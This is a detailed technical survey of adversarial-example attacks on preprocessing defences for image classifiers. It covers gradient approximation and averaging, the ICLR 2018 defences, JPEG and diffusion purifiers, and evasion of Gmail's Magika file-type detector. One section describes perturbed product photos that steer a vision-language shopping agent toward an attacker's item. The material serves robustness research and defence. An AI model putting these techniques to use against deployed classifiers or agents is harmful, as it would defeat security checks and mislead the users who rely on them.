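The attacker estimates the right-hand side at each step by drawing k transformations, calculating a gradient through each, and averaging the gradients. The attacker needs to know the distribution of transformations, but not which one the defender will draw.

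An attacker can defeat some randomised defences by averaging gradients over only a few random draws. Stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off units inside the network, had looked strong in tests that took a single step along a single random gradient. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031. Accuracy was still below 10% when they counted an image as correctly classified if the network got it right in at least one of ten runs.

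Some preprocessors are both random and impossible to differentiate, and the attacker can then combine the two methods. Total variance minimisation is an example. At each step the attacker reconstructs the current image k times, with different pixels dropped each time, and averages the classifier's gradients at the k reconstructions:

(1/k) Σ ∇f(zᵢ), with zᵢ = gᵢ(x)

Here gᵢ is the preprocessor with its i-th random draw. The attacker never has to differentiate the optimisation that produces the reconstruction.

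### Long computations and reparameterisation

Some preprocessors run a loop that improves the reconstruction a little at each pass. Differentiating the loop multiplies together the effects of all the passes, so the gradient can become too small or too large to help an attacker choose a step. Over a hundred passes, for example, a gradient that shrinks by a tenth at each pass falls to less than 0.003% of its original size, and one that grows by a tenth at each pass reaches nearly 14,000 times its original size.

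The remedy is to search only among images that the preprocessor leaves unchanged. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h such that

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

and writes the adversarial image as x′ = h(z). The defended model's output is then f(h(z)), which no longer contains the loop. The attacker adjusts z to raise the loss while keeping h(z) close to the original image.

Athalye and colleagues had in mind preprocessors that replace the input with the nearest image a generative model can produce. The model's generator G turns a list of numbers z into an image, so h can be G. An ideal preprocessor would leave any image G(z) unchanged, because the model can already produce it. If some G(z) near x fools the classifier, the preprocessor offers no protection against it.

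### The defences at ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues studied how common obfuscated gradients were in defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They examined the nine papers whose defences claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

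| Defence | Dataset | Gradient problem | Budget | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
| Guo and colleagues' transformations | ImageNet | shattered | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | stochastic | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
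| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | stochastic | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | vanishing or exploding | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | vanishing or exploding | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none found | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none found | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

The two defences without obfuscated gradients train the classifier on adversarial examples, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their claimed accuracy. Local intrinsic dimensionality is a method for detecting adversarial examples that its inventors had not meant as a defence. It failed even against an oblivious attacker who made the classifier very confident in the wrong answer. Three of the seven, thermometer encoding, PixelDefend and Guo and colleagues' transformations, came with proposals to combine them with adversarial training,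 but the table shows each without adversarial training.

Combining a preprocessing defence with adversarial training did not always help. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had achieved 80% accuracy under its designers' attack, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone. Athalye and colleagues argue that the network had not learned to resist a stronger attack because it had trained against the designers' weaker one.

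#### Guo and colleagues' transformations

Athalye and colleagues first repeated the original result on a different classifier, Inception-v3, and confirmed that the strongest transformations kept accuracy above 60% under existing attacks. They then chose an attack to suit each transformation. Cropping and rescaling is random but differentiable, so they used EOT. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression are deterministic but involve rounding, so they used BPDA with the identity function. Total variance minimisation and quilting needed both methods.

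Guo and colleagues had expected quilting to be especially hard to attack, because they thought the search for the best seams would interfere with differentiable approximations. With BPDA, the attacker does not need to approximate the seams or the choice of patches. The attacker quilts the image, uses the classifier's gradient to work out how to change each pixel of the quilt to cause an error, and makes those changes to the unquilted image. The attacker then quilts the changed image, possibly with different patches, and repeats the process.

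The attacks were targeted, with a wrong class chosen at random for each of 1,000 ImageNet images. They succeeded every time against the strongest transformation, reducing accuracy to 0%. An attacker could therefore choose which of the other 999 classes the classifier would output.

These attacks needed very little noise, although the published figures for the budget differ. Athalye and colleagues say they used the smallest budget in Guo and colleagues' paper. In the text they give it as a root-mean-square change of 0.05, or a normalised dissimilarity of 0.01, but in their summary table they give 0.005. The 0.05 is probably a misprint, and the 0.005 and 0.01 are probably the same budget in different units. If the values in a picture have a root-mean-square of 0.5, a change of 0.005 gives a dissimilarity of 0.01. A change of 0.05 would give 0.1, which is more than the 0.08 that Guo and colleagues'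 strong attacks approached.

On that reading, the typical change was about 1.3 of the 255 brightness levels. Guo and colleagues had reported about 65% accuracy for quilting under transfer attacks with a dissimilarity of 0.06. When the attacker took the preprocessor into account, noise a sixth as strong reduced the defence's accuracy to zero. The classifiers differed, so the comparison is not exact, but the choice of network is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

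Guo and colleagues' measurements still hold. They concerned attackers who were unaware of the transformation, and Athalye and colleagues reproduced the protection reported against such attackers. But the result refutes the idea that the transformations erase all sufficiently small noise, and the expectation that randomness and non-differentiability would stop an informed attacker. Athalye and colleagues' statement that Guo and colleagues "do not succeed in white-box attacks" is a little misleading, because Guo and colleagues never gave an attacker access to the transformation.

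Athalye and colleagues attacked each transformation separately and did not test the combination of cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting that had performed best. They justify this with earlier evidence that combining defences usually adds little to the strongest one. They also note, after corresponding with Guo and colleagues, that the defence may be stronger against an attacker who does not know exactly how the quilting works.

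#### Random resizing and padding

Cihang Xie and colleagues proposed a simpler random defence in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017). The defender enlarges a 299-by-299 image to a random size below 331 by 331, places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame, and fills the rest of the frame with black pixels. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) records that this method, combined with an adversarially trained network, took second place among the defences in a contest at the 2017 NIPS conference.

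Unlike Guo and colleagues, this group did test attackers who knew about the preprocessing. In the hardest test, the attacker knew the possible sizes and positions but not which ones the defender would pick. The group chose 21 patterns of size and position and, for 500 images, looked for noise that fooled the classifier under all 21. Inception-v3 still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had got right when clean. The group considered a larger attack "computationally impossible" and thought it might not converge.

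The 21 patterns are a tiny sample of the 12,528 possible ones, which cover 32 sizes and every position for each size. Athalye and colleagues found that noise made for a few fixed patterns worked less well on the rest. With EOT, the attacker draws new patterns at every step, so the noise has to work across the whole distribution.

At ε = 0.031, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%, and targeted attacks succeeded 100% of the time. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs. The original evaluation had used an attacker who knew the defence, but the attacker's search was weak, which made the defence look robust.

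#### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend uses a generative model that estimates how probable an image is. Its designers argued that adversarial examples mostly lie where natural images are improbable, so the defender looks for the most probable image within a small distance of the input and classifies that instead. On CIFAR-10 they reported 46% accuracy at ε = 0.031. They dismissed the possibility of attacking the whole system because the search takes many steps, so gradients require a lot of computation and are prone to vanish.

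BPDA calculates gradients without going through PixelDefend's search. The identity function is a natural substitute for PixelDefend in this calculation, because PixelDefend's output has to stay within a small distance of its input. Using BPDA, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust.

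Defense-GAN resisted attack better. It uses a generator G, trained to produce images that look like the training data, here MNIST digits. For each input x, the defender searches for the z that makes G(z) as close as possible to x, then classifies G(z). The original paper had tested an attack that differentiates through the whole search. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, the attack fooled the weakest version of the defence only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. An attack with no limit should always succeed, so these low rates suggested a problem with the attack.

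Athalye and colleagues first used reparameterisation. They searched for a z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where the first term keeps the generated digit close to the original, ℓ is low when the classifier gives a wrong answer, and c sets the balance between them. They found an adversarial digit for every image, with an average distortion 1.46 times what the undefended classifier required. Images that the generator can produce may therefore still be adversarial, and returning an input to that set does not make it safe.

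These digits would defeat a defender who always found the nearest image the generator can produce. They did not defeat Defense-GAN, because its search is imperfect. When the generator could reproduce a digit exactly, the search often returned a different image, and the attack failed.

Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real search with BPDA and brought accuracy down to 55%. They give the success rate as 45% in the main text and 50% in the appendix. The perturbations were also fairly large for such small images. Athalye and colleagues divide the ℓ2 length by the number of pixels, so their maximum of 0.0051 corresponds to a length of about 4 on a 784-pixel digit, the same as turning 16 pixels from black to white. They have strong evidence against the theory behind Defense-GAN but much weaker evidence against the system as built.

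### Preprocessors that change the image more

If the identity substitute works because g(x) is close to the original image x, a defender could try to make the two very different. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (Xiao and Zheng, 2019) takes this approach. Its preprocessor adds strong adversarial noise, made to fool a second, simpler network. Xiao and Zheng then train the main classifier on images with this noise so that it learns to recognise them.

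By changing how they trained the second network, they could vary how far the average preprocessed image lay from the original. They measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA with the identity:

| Second network | Distance of the average output from x | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.005 | 81.8% | 30.6% |
| Trained for 5 rounds | 0.067 | 83.0% | 46.4% |
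| Trained for 20 rounds | 0.136 | 82.7% | 62.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.272 | 82.9% | 80.5% |

The attack gets weaker as the preprocessor moves further from the identity, which supports the account of why the identity works. Clean accuracy hardly changes down the table because the classifier has trained on the altered images, but it is about ten points below an undefended network's 92.9%. A defender can therefore give up g(x) ≈ x, but must retrain the classifier and lose some accuracy on ordinary images.

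It is much less clear whether the final 80.5% reflects real robustness. Xiao and Zheng say that their defence relies on the gradient of g being hard to estimate. They tried other substitutes, EOT with 500 draws, a learned version of reparameterisation, and attacks without gradients. The most effective was a transfer attack made on a separate network, which reduced accuracy to 78.1%. An attacker with full knowledge should do at least as well as one working from another network, so the white-box attacks had probably not found the worst images. Xiao and Zheng also ran all these tests themselves.

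A more recent comparison shows how a poor substitute for a defence can make that defence look stronger than it is. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested preprocessors ranging from simple blurring to diffusion models, which rebuild an image by adding noise and removing it in stages. They made adversarial examples through one diffusion-based preprocessor, with a budget of 4/255, and tried them on the others. The examples made with BPDA and EOT fooled the classifier 81.8% of the time behind a Gaussian blur and 54.2% behind JPEG, but only 15.8% behind DiffPure, a well-known diffusion defence.

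Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each preprocessor changes a clean image. Blurring and JPEG change it little, but diffusion models make larger, structured changes, so using the identity as a substitute gives the attacker poor gradients. When the team calculated gradients through the diffusion process itself, shortened to three steps, the success rate against DiffPure rose from 15.8% to 63.6% with the same budget. Most of DiffPure's apparent resistance to BPDA therefore came from the attacker's choice of substitute.

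Researchers still test new defences using BPDA with the identity as the substitute for the preprocessor. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which presents a method for reconstructing images before classification, uses it for its white-box attacks, with up to 200 steps and 20 random draws per step. More steps and draws make the gradient estimate less noisy, but they cannot correct a substitute that behaves differently from the preprocessor. If this attack breaks a defence, the defence has certainly failed, but a defence that survives may still be vulnerable to BPDA with a better substitute.

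### The same budget with a different attacker

JPEG compression allows the cleanest comparison because researchers have tested it against several kinds of attack while holding everything else fixed. Räber and colleagues placed it in front of a ResNet-50 that correctly classified 70.30% of clean, compressed ImageNet images. They then ran ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| How the attacker calculated gradients | Accuracy |
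|---|---|
| Through the classifier only (oblivious) | 60.76% |
| BPDA with the identity | 10.01% |
| Through a smooth version of JPEG | 5.19% |
| BPDA with a network trained to imitate JPEG | 0.24% |

JPEG appears to remove nearly all the harm done by noise of this size when tested only against the oblivious attack, but practically none when tested against the last attack. *DRIFT* (2025), a paper on a competing defence, reports a similar result at half the budget (4/255). With BPDA and EOT, JPEG had 0% accuracy on all four classifiers tested, although their clean accuracy ranged from 45% to 81%.

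Every attack in Räber and colleagues' experiment changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. JPEG compression made most of this noise harmless, but only when the attacker had ignored JPEG. Keeping the noise within the size limit therefore did not ensure that preprocessing would remove it.

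## The case for defending against an attacker who does not know the preprocessing

In Räber and colleagues' test, JPEG compression left a classifier 61% accurate against an attacker who ignored it and 0.24% accurate against one who had studied it. Which figure matters to a deployed system depends on who is likely to attack it. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) point out in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* that real adversaries rarely have perfect knowledge of the whole system. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) add in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that attackers usually have easier options than computing gradients. They think a deployed defence should make an attack difficult enough that the machine-learning model is no longer the weakest part of the system. Carlini, a co-author of both papers,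 had earlier seen "no justification" for studying unaware attackers.

Nasr and colleagues studied how Gmail checks attachments. After a quick scan for known malware, a neural network called Magika identifies each file's type and sends the file to a scanner for that type. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF, the file goes to the wrong scanner. Gmail used the same Magika weights that Google had published, so an outsider could attack the exact network. The team changed 13 bytes per file and made Magika misidentify files in 90% of cases without breaking them. They also got a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account.

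Companies often build on public models, so attackers can have the weights of a deployed model. They are less likely to know how the company preprocesses inputs. This is the oblivious attacker's position, and it is more common in practice than it may sound.

### A cheap layer among several

Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) developed their earlier JPEG defence into *SHIELD*, with deployment in mind. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. SHIELD picks a quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80 at random for each block, so neighbouring blocks can lose different amounts of detail. Four networks, each retrained on images at one of these qualities, then classify the result and vote. The random choice makes the transformation harder to estimate. An attacker can know the four qualities but will not guess which one was used for each of the roughly 1,400 blocks in a 299-by-299 image.

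SHIELD was tested on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The attacker had the original ResNet-50 and did not know about the defence. The two FGSM attacks used ε = 4 levels out of 255, and the table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | No attack | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | Iterated FGSM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 74.8 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 55.2 | 45.1 |
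| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 62.4 | 55.8 |
| SHIELD | 72.1 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 65.6 | 59.3 |

SHIELD loses less accuracy on clean images than heavy JPEG compression does, and it outperforms both mild and heavy compression against the two FGSM attacks. Mild compression does better than SHIELD against Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, which change the image less. Das and colleagues write that SHIELD eliminates up to 94% of black-box attacks. That figure is the share of the accuracy lost to DeepFool that SHIELD regained, and the same calculation gives about 71% for FGSM. Part of SHIELD's gain comes from the four retrained networks, because the attacker did not have them.

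The defence is also fast. Compressing all 50,000 images took 150 seconds on a desktop computer, or 3 milliseconds each, while total variation denoising took at least 22 times as long as plain JPEG. These times do not include running the networks, and SHIELD has to run four instead of one. A simpler version, which votes over three JPEG quality levels, came 16th out of more than 100 entries in the NIPS 2017 defence contest.

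Das and colleagues call their approach "not a panacea" and recommend using it as one of several layers of protection, as is usual in computer security. Gmail, for example, sends any file whose name ends in .pdf to the PDF scanner, whatever Magika predicts. Nasr and colleagues therefore had to remove the extension from their malicious file, and some recipients' computers will not know how to open a file without one. The extension rule does not depend on the neural network, so fooling the network does not bypass it. Two preprocessors in front of one classifier are much less independent, because a single perturbation can get past both.

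### Working out the preprocessing through queries

An attacker who has neither the weights nor the preprocessor can still submit images and see the outputs. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label. It starts from a heavily altered image that the classifier already gets wrong, then moves it gradually towards the original while keeping the label wrong. The paper presents such attacks as more robust to simple defences than attacks that use gradients or class scores.

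Sitawarin and colleagues found that ordinary preprocessing hinders an attacker who does not know about it. They attacked a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with several methods that use only the model's predicted label, and measured the average ℓ2 length of the smallest perturbation each method could find. With one preprocessor in front of the classifier, an attack that ignored it needed perturbations up to seven times as long. This supports the defender's case, since nearly every vision system resizes or compresses its inputs anyway.

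In one of their examples, noise in pixels that the preprocessing discards accounts for almost all of the extra length. HopSkipJump, a later attack of the same kind, needed perturbations with an average ℓ2 length of 3.6 against the classifier alone. It needed 16.5 when the system first shrank images from 1024 by 1024 pixels to 224 by 224 by discarding all but about one pixel in 21. An attacker who does not know about the shrinking spreads noise over all the original pixels. For noise of a given strength, the ℓ2 length grows with the square root of the number of pixels, here by a factor of 4.6, which raises 3.6 to roughly 16.5.

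The preprocessor in this example really does erase 95% of the pixels the attacker changed. Yet it gives no protection against someone who knows which pixels survive, because that person changes only those. Sitawarin and colleagues do this by attacking the small image and then looking for the smallest change to the large one that shrinks to the result. Let M be the matrix that computes each small pixel as a weighted sum of large ones, x the original large image, u its small version and u′ the adversarial small image. The adversarial large image is

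x′ = x + M⁺(u′ − u)

where M⁺, the pseudo-inverse of M, picks the smallest change that has the required effect. Rounding and JPEG compression need another method, because many small test changes disappear before they reach the classifier and the attacker learns nothing from them. The team therefore preprocesses each test image before sending it, and estimates the gradient from the changes that remain. With these methods they needed about as little noise as against the classifier alone.

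The attacker does not have to know the preprocessor beforehand. Sitawarin and colleagues often identified a commonly used one with only a few hundred queries, each returning a single label. Estimating a single gradient by small trial changes can take far more queries, and the attacker has to identify the preprocessor only once for all later images. Knowing the preprocessor also matters more than the choice of attack, since the least efficient attack that took it into account did better than every attack that ignored it. Similarly, in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, most defences of the resizing step itself failed against a label-only attack designed for the resizing and the classifier together.

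A defender can limit queries or make them less informative. Sitawarin and colleagues cite two studies in which adding a little random noise to every input impeded all the label-only attacks of the time. But some attackers do not need queries.

### Guessing the preprocessing without queries

The perturbations that Wang and colleagues made through a three-step diffusion purifier also show how well an attacker can do by guessing. This attacker had the classifier, an ordinary ResNet-50, but no access to the defended system, and so could not check whether the perturbations would also work against the defender's purifier. The team tried them on eight purifiers with a budget of 4/255. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified for five of these purifiers, the last three of which use diffusion models.

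| Defender's purifier | No attack | Oblivious PGD | Attack made through a Gaussian blur | Attack made through the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 13.0 | 31.4 | 99.8 | 94.2 |
| JPEG | 10.6 | 19.4 | 39.4 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 63.6 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
| SSNI | 2.2 | 6.2 | 16.2 | 91.2 |

Oblivious PGD has little effect on DiffPure, which misclassifies 6.0% of the attacked images, compared with 4.8% when there is no attack. The attack made through the other diffusion model fooled it more than ten times as often. That attack's success rate across all eight purifiers ranged from 58.0% to 96.2%, with an average of 79.5%. Wang and colleagues report an average of 80.4%, which includes the classifier with no purifier.

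The attacker's guess about the preprocessing has to be reasonable. Perturbations made through a blur hardly affected the three diffusion purifiers in the table, probably because these perturbations relied on changes that a stronger purifier removes. The diffusion surrogate also closely matched most of its targets, since four of the five diffusion purifiers tested used the same setting of 150 noise steps. The fifth, MimicDiffusion, had a very different setting and still failed on 80.8% of the images.

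A more important limit is that the attacker and defender share a classifier. The experiment does not show how often an attack would work if the attacker lacked the classifier's weights and had to guess both the network and the purifier. Still, hiding the purifier gave a public classifier little protection. Wang and colleagues warn that switching at random between purifiers may not help either, if one perturbation can defeat all of them.

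### Agents that read web pages

AI agents that shop or browse for a user often combine a public model with private preprocessing. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes images and text. The agent sees a web-shop page with five products as a 960 by 540 pixel image and has to pick the product the user asked for. The attacker controls the photo of one wrong product and wants the agent to choose that product.

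The attacker may change each colour value in that photo by up to 64 of the 255 levels. People can see such a change, but two annotators identified the products at least as accurately as in clean photos. Any seller can download the model and compute an attack on it. In the main threat model, the seller knows the model and the task but not the defence.

This oblivious attacker can still plan for common image processing. Lin and colleagues prepared eight perturbations for every page and optimised three of them to survive random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur, because images on the web often go through such processing. They scored each defence on whichever of the eight damaged it most. The adaptive attacker also knows the defence. It starts from one of these perturbations and optimises it through the defence for 60 steps, on the same page that the agent will see.

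JPEG-60 compresses the page at quality 60, and GN-16 adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 16 levels. DC-4 adds noise and rebuilds the page by running a diffusion model four times. DC-4⁺ does the same with more noise over most of the page. On clean pages, the four defences reduce accuracy by between 3.0 and 5.3 percentage points. The table shows accuracy on 60 attacked pages, with 95% intervals in brackets.

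| Defence | Attacker unaware of the defence | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG-60 | 40.0% [28.3, 51.7] | 8.3% [1.7, 16.7] |
| GN-16 | 39.6% [28.3, 51.3] | 12.1% [5.0, 20.0] |
| DC-4 | 87.5% [79.2, 94.2] | 57.5% [45.0, 70.0] |
| DC-4⁺ | 89.2% [81.7, 95.8] | 80.8% [70.8, 90.0] |

JPEG-60 lost about four-fifths of its accuracy when the attacker knew about it, and GN-16 lost more than two-thirds. The test used only 60 pages, but the intervals for these two defences do not overlap. Neither defence had helped much even when the attacker did not know about it. With no defence, the agent picked the attacker's product on 43 of the 60 pages, so it was right on 28% at most, and JPEG-60 raised that by only about 12 points. The diffusion purifiers did much better against both attackers, although a stronger adaptive attack could lower their accuracy.

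A second experiment shows that the attacker does not need to know the exact compression quality. The agent answered questions about text in photographs. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels, and the defender compressed the photographs at JPEG quality 20, which the attacker had not been told. The agent's accuracy was 66.9% [58.7, 74.9] against several perturbations, including one that Lin and colleagues had optimised to survive JPEG qualities from 60 to 95. When they added a perturbation optimised for qualities from 10 to 95, accuracy fell to 57.1% [48.7, 65.6].

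### Secrets that a defender can replace

A preprocessor's design is a poor secret because there are few plausible designs. An attacker can try the common image formats, filters and public diffusion models one by one, or prepare for all of them at once. If the design leaks, the defender can only switch to another from the same short list. A cryptographic key is a better secret because there are far too many possible keys to try, even for an attacker who knows exactly how the system works. Nasr and colleagues tested both kinds of secret on Magika.

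Magika reads only three 512-byte segments of a file, from the start, middle and end. A defender can move these segments by up to a few hundred bytes, vary their lengths, and keep the new positions secret. Attacks made on a single substitute network then transferred much less often. But an attacker can train many substitutes, each with randomly chosen positions, and look for changes that fool all of them. With up to 4,096 substitutes, the success rate rose above 90%. An attacker who could also query the system needed less computing power, because they could narrow down the positions by sending files with shifted contents.

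The defence that Gmail adopted uses AES, a standard cipher. The system splits the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and scrambles each block with a secret key, and the network learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. AES normally applies at least ten rounds of scrambling. Nasr and colleagues apply only one, because further rounds destroy the patterns the network needs and reduce its accuracy. The single round adds less than a microsecond per file.

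The assumed attacker knew the whole training method except the key and the random choices, and had similar training data but not the defender's own dataset. This attacker trained 512 substitute networks with different keys and searched for changes that fooled them all. Changing 50 bytes then fooled the real network only 20% of the time, whereas changing 13 bytes had worked 90% of the time before the defence was added. Some of those successes may be ordinary errors, since changing many bytes at random can also cause them. Shumailov and others made an earlier attempt to use cryptography against transferred attacks with *Sitatapatra*, which they proposed in 2019.

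Keyed preprocessing leaves all 50 of the attacker's changed bytes in the input, in scrambled form. The defence works because changes computed with the wrong key rarely have the intended effect, so its success is not evidence that preprocessing erases small perturbations. Most image preprocessors need their output to stay close to their input. Keyed preprocessing gives this up, so the defender has to train a network for each key. Nasr and colleagues are unsure whether a network could learn from scrambled data in tasks where the patterns are subtler than those that distinguish file types.

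The AES key partly meets Carlini and colleagues' condition that a secret be easy to replace, since choosing a new key is easy but training a new network takes work. It is less certain that the key meets their other condition, that queries cannot reveal it. One round of AES would be far too weak to protect a message, but it does better here, mainly because the attacker sees only the network's answer and not the scrambled bytes. Nasr and colleagues concede that an attacker who can make many queries, or who has full access to the system, could still get past the defence, but they claim that publishing a version of the model without the key no longer gives an attacker an advantage.

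### What a test against oblivious attackers can support

A test against an attacker who does not know the preprocessing supports claims only about the attacks it includes. For example, Räber and colleagues found that JPEG kept a ResNet-50 about 61% accurate against ten steps of PGD at 8/255 when the attacker computed the gradients through the classifier alone. Accuracy was lower under better-informed attacks, so any claim based on this result must state how the gradients were computed.

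The claim has to name the attack as well as the attacker's knowledge, because attackers who don't know the preprocessing vary widely in how much damage they do. Lin and colleagues tested JPEG and blur defences from earlier research on their web-shop pages. The agent kept an accuracy of 95% to 97% against one published attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255, but 28% to 32% against their own perturbations, which had a budget of 64/255 and were optimised to survive ordinary web processing. The larger budget explains some of this gap, but neither attacker knew which defence the agent used.

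A defender who claims protection in deployment also has to explain why attackers will stay unaware of the preprocessing. A secret key combined with query limits is one such explanation. If the defence is JPEG compression at an undisclosed quality, there is little reason to expect attackers to stay unaware, since they can identify it in a few hundred queries or prepare for the whole range of qualities in advance.

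## Whether a small perturbation can survive lossy preprocessing

Knowing the preprocessor helps an attacker only if some perturbations within the budget can survive it. Defenders expect that few will, because adversarial noise is small. Their critics think the noise disappeared in early tests only because nobody had designed it to survive.

Being small does not guarantee that a perturbation will be removed, because any preprocessor that gives different outputs for different images must let some small changes through. Suppose a preprocessor g erased every change of up to 8 levels per value, so that g(x′) = g(x) for any two images x and x′ that differ by at most that much. We can turn a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a lorry in 32 such changes, because no value has to change by more than 255 levels in total. The output of g would stay the same at every step, so it would be the same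 for the cat and the lorry.

The defence could still work, because most of the images along that path are unnatural blends of cat and lorry. g only needs to erase small changes around natural photographs, or just those that would alter the label. Whether JPEG compression does this depends on which patterns it removes.

### Noise across the whole image

A signed step moves nearly every pixel, so "localized" can only describe how some perturbations look. Chuan Guo and colleagues used the word in an earlier paper, but in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) write that attacks almost always produce "small pixel-wise perturbations dispersed across an image". The two descriptions agree only if "localized" refers to differences between neighbouring pixels.

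Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Mask-Based Adversarial Defense Scheme*, tested how well attacks work after part of the perturbation is removed. They attacked a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, deleted a random share of each perturbation, and added the rest back to the clean image. For most attacks, accuracy did not improve much until they had deleted at least 60% of the perturbation. The Carlini–Wagner attack was more sensitive to deletion, as expected, since it looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

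This shows that most of these attacks used more noise than they needed. It does not prove that the noise is spread out, since random deletion would weaken noise in one corner by about the same proportion. Total variance minimisation drops only half of the values at random, so if the same figures held for ImageNet, dropping pixels would achieve little and most of the protection would have to come from the smoothing.

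### One JPEG block by hand

For each block of 8 by 8 pixels, a JPEG encoder calculates a discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the 64 brightness values as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient measures how much of one fixed wave pattern the block contains. The lowest pattern is uniform, and the highest alternates from pixel to pixel like a checkerboard. The coefficient for frequencies u and v is

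C(u,v) = ¼ · a(u) · a(v) · Σ B(x,y) · cos((2x+1)uπ/16) · cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

where B(x,y) is the brightness at position (x,y), the sum runs over all 64 pixels, and a is 1/√2 for frequency 0 and 1 for the others.

The encoder then divides each coefficient by a rounding step and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies by the same step. Only the rounding, which is coarser for fine patterns, loses brightness information. Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, reproduce the standard table of steps and the rule for scaling it. At quality 75 the encoder halves every entry, so the steps run from 5 to 60.5, and 38 of the 64 are 25 or more. (Their formula for the DCT contains a misprint, a(u) = 0 for every frequency above 0, which would delete everything but the lowest coefficient.)

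If an attacker changes each pixel in a plain grey 64-pixel block by 4 levels, up or down at random, the squared changes add up to 64 × 16 = 1,024. The DCT preserves this total and spreads it over 64 coefficients, so each one has a mean square change of 16 and a typical change of about 4. Where the rounding step is about 50, a coefficient that starts at zero has to reach about 25 before it rounds to anything else, so a change of 4 is rounded away. Some noise survives in the coarsest patterns, because 11 of the coefficients have steps of 8 or less.

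Now suppose the attacker raises all 64 pixels by 4. The lowest coefficient changes by ¼ × ½ × 64 × 4 = 32, and the others do not change. The rounding step for the lowest coefficient is 8, so the change is exactly four steps and JPEG preserves it. The table shows two more patterns with the same budget.

| Change to the block | Coefficient it changes most | Size of that change | Rounding step | Change after JPEG |
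|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random +4 or −4 at each pixel | none in particular | about 4 | mostly 25 or more | usually 0 |
| +4 everywhere | lowest | 32 | 8 | 32 |
| +4 in the left half, −4 in the right half | lowest left-to-right wave | 29.0 | 5.5 | 27.5 |
| Checkerboard of +4 and −4 | highest | 26.3 | 49.5 | 49.5 |

JPEG nearly doubles the checkerboard perturbation, even though a checkerboard is the finest pattern a block can hold and would be expected to disappear. All 64 pixels contribute to the same coefficient, which ends up just past half a rounding step and so rounds up to a full step. A checkerboard of +3 and −3 reaches only 19.7, which rounds to zero. Survival therefore depends not only on how finely the noise varies but also on whether the changes add up in one coefficient or scatter over many.

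The uniform shift shows only that a small change can survive. Brightening a photograph by 4 levels out of 255 does not by itself fool a classifier. An attacker needs a pattern that survives compression and pushes the classifier towards a wrong answer.

### Attacking through a differentiable JPEG

Shin and Song found such patterns by building a version of JPEG that has useful gradients. Most of the format is already differentiable. Converting red, green and blue to brightness and colour is a matrix multiplication, storing colour at half the resolution is an average over four pixels, and the DCT is a weighted sum. Only the rounding has a slope of zero. If [t] is the whole number nearest to t, Shin and Song replace [t] with

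[t] + (t − [t])³

This differs from true rounding by at most 0.125. Its slope is 3(t − [t])², which is zero at whole numbers and rises to 0.75 halfway between them. The attack so gets its strongest gradients from coefficients close to rounding the other way, where a small change has a large effect, whereas BPDA with the identity treats every coefficient as equally easy to move.

They attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images with ten steps of iterated FGSM, and tested the results with an ordinary JPEG encoder. Noise made for one compression quality often failed at another, so they also attacked four versions of the model at once, one without compression and three with JPEG at qualities 75, 50 and 25. At each step, this combined attack gave more weight to the versions it was fooling least. The table shows accuracy in per cent with a perturbation budget of 3/255.

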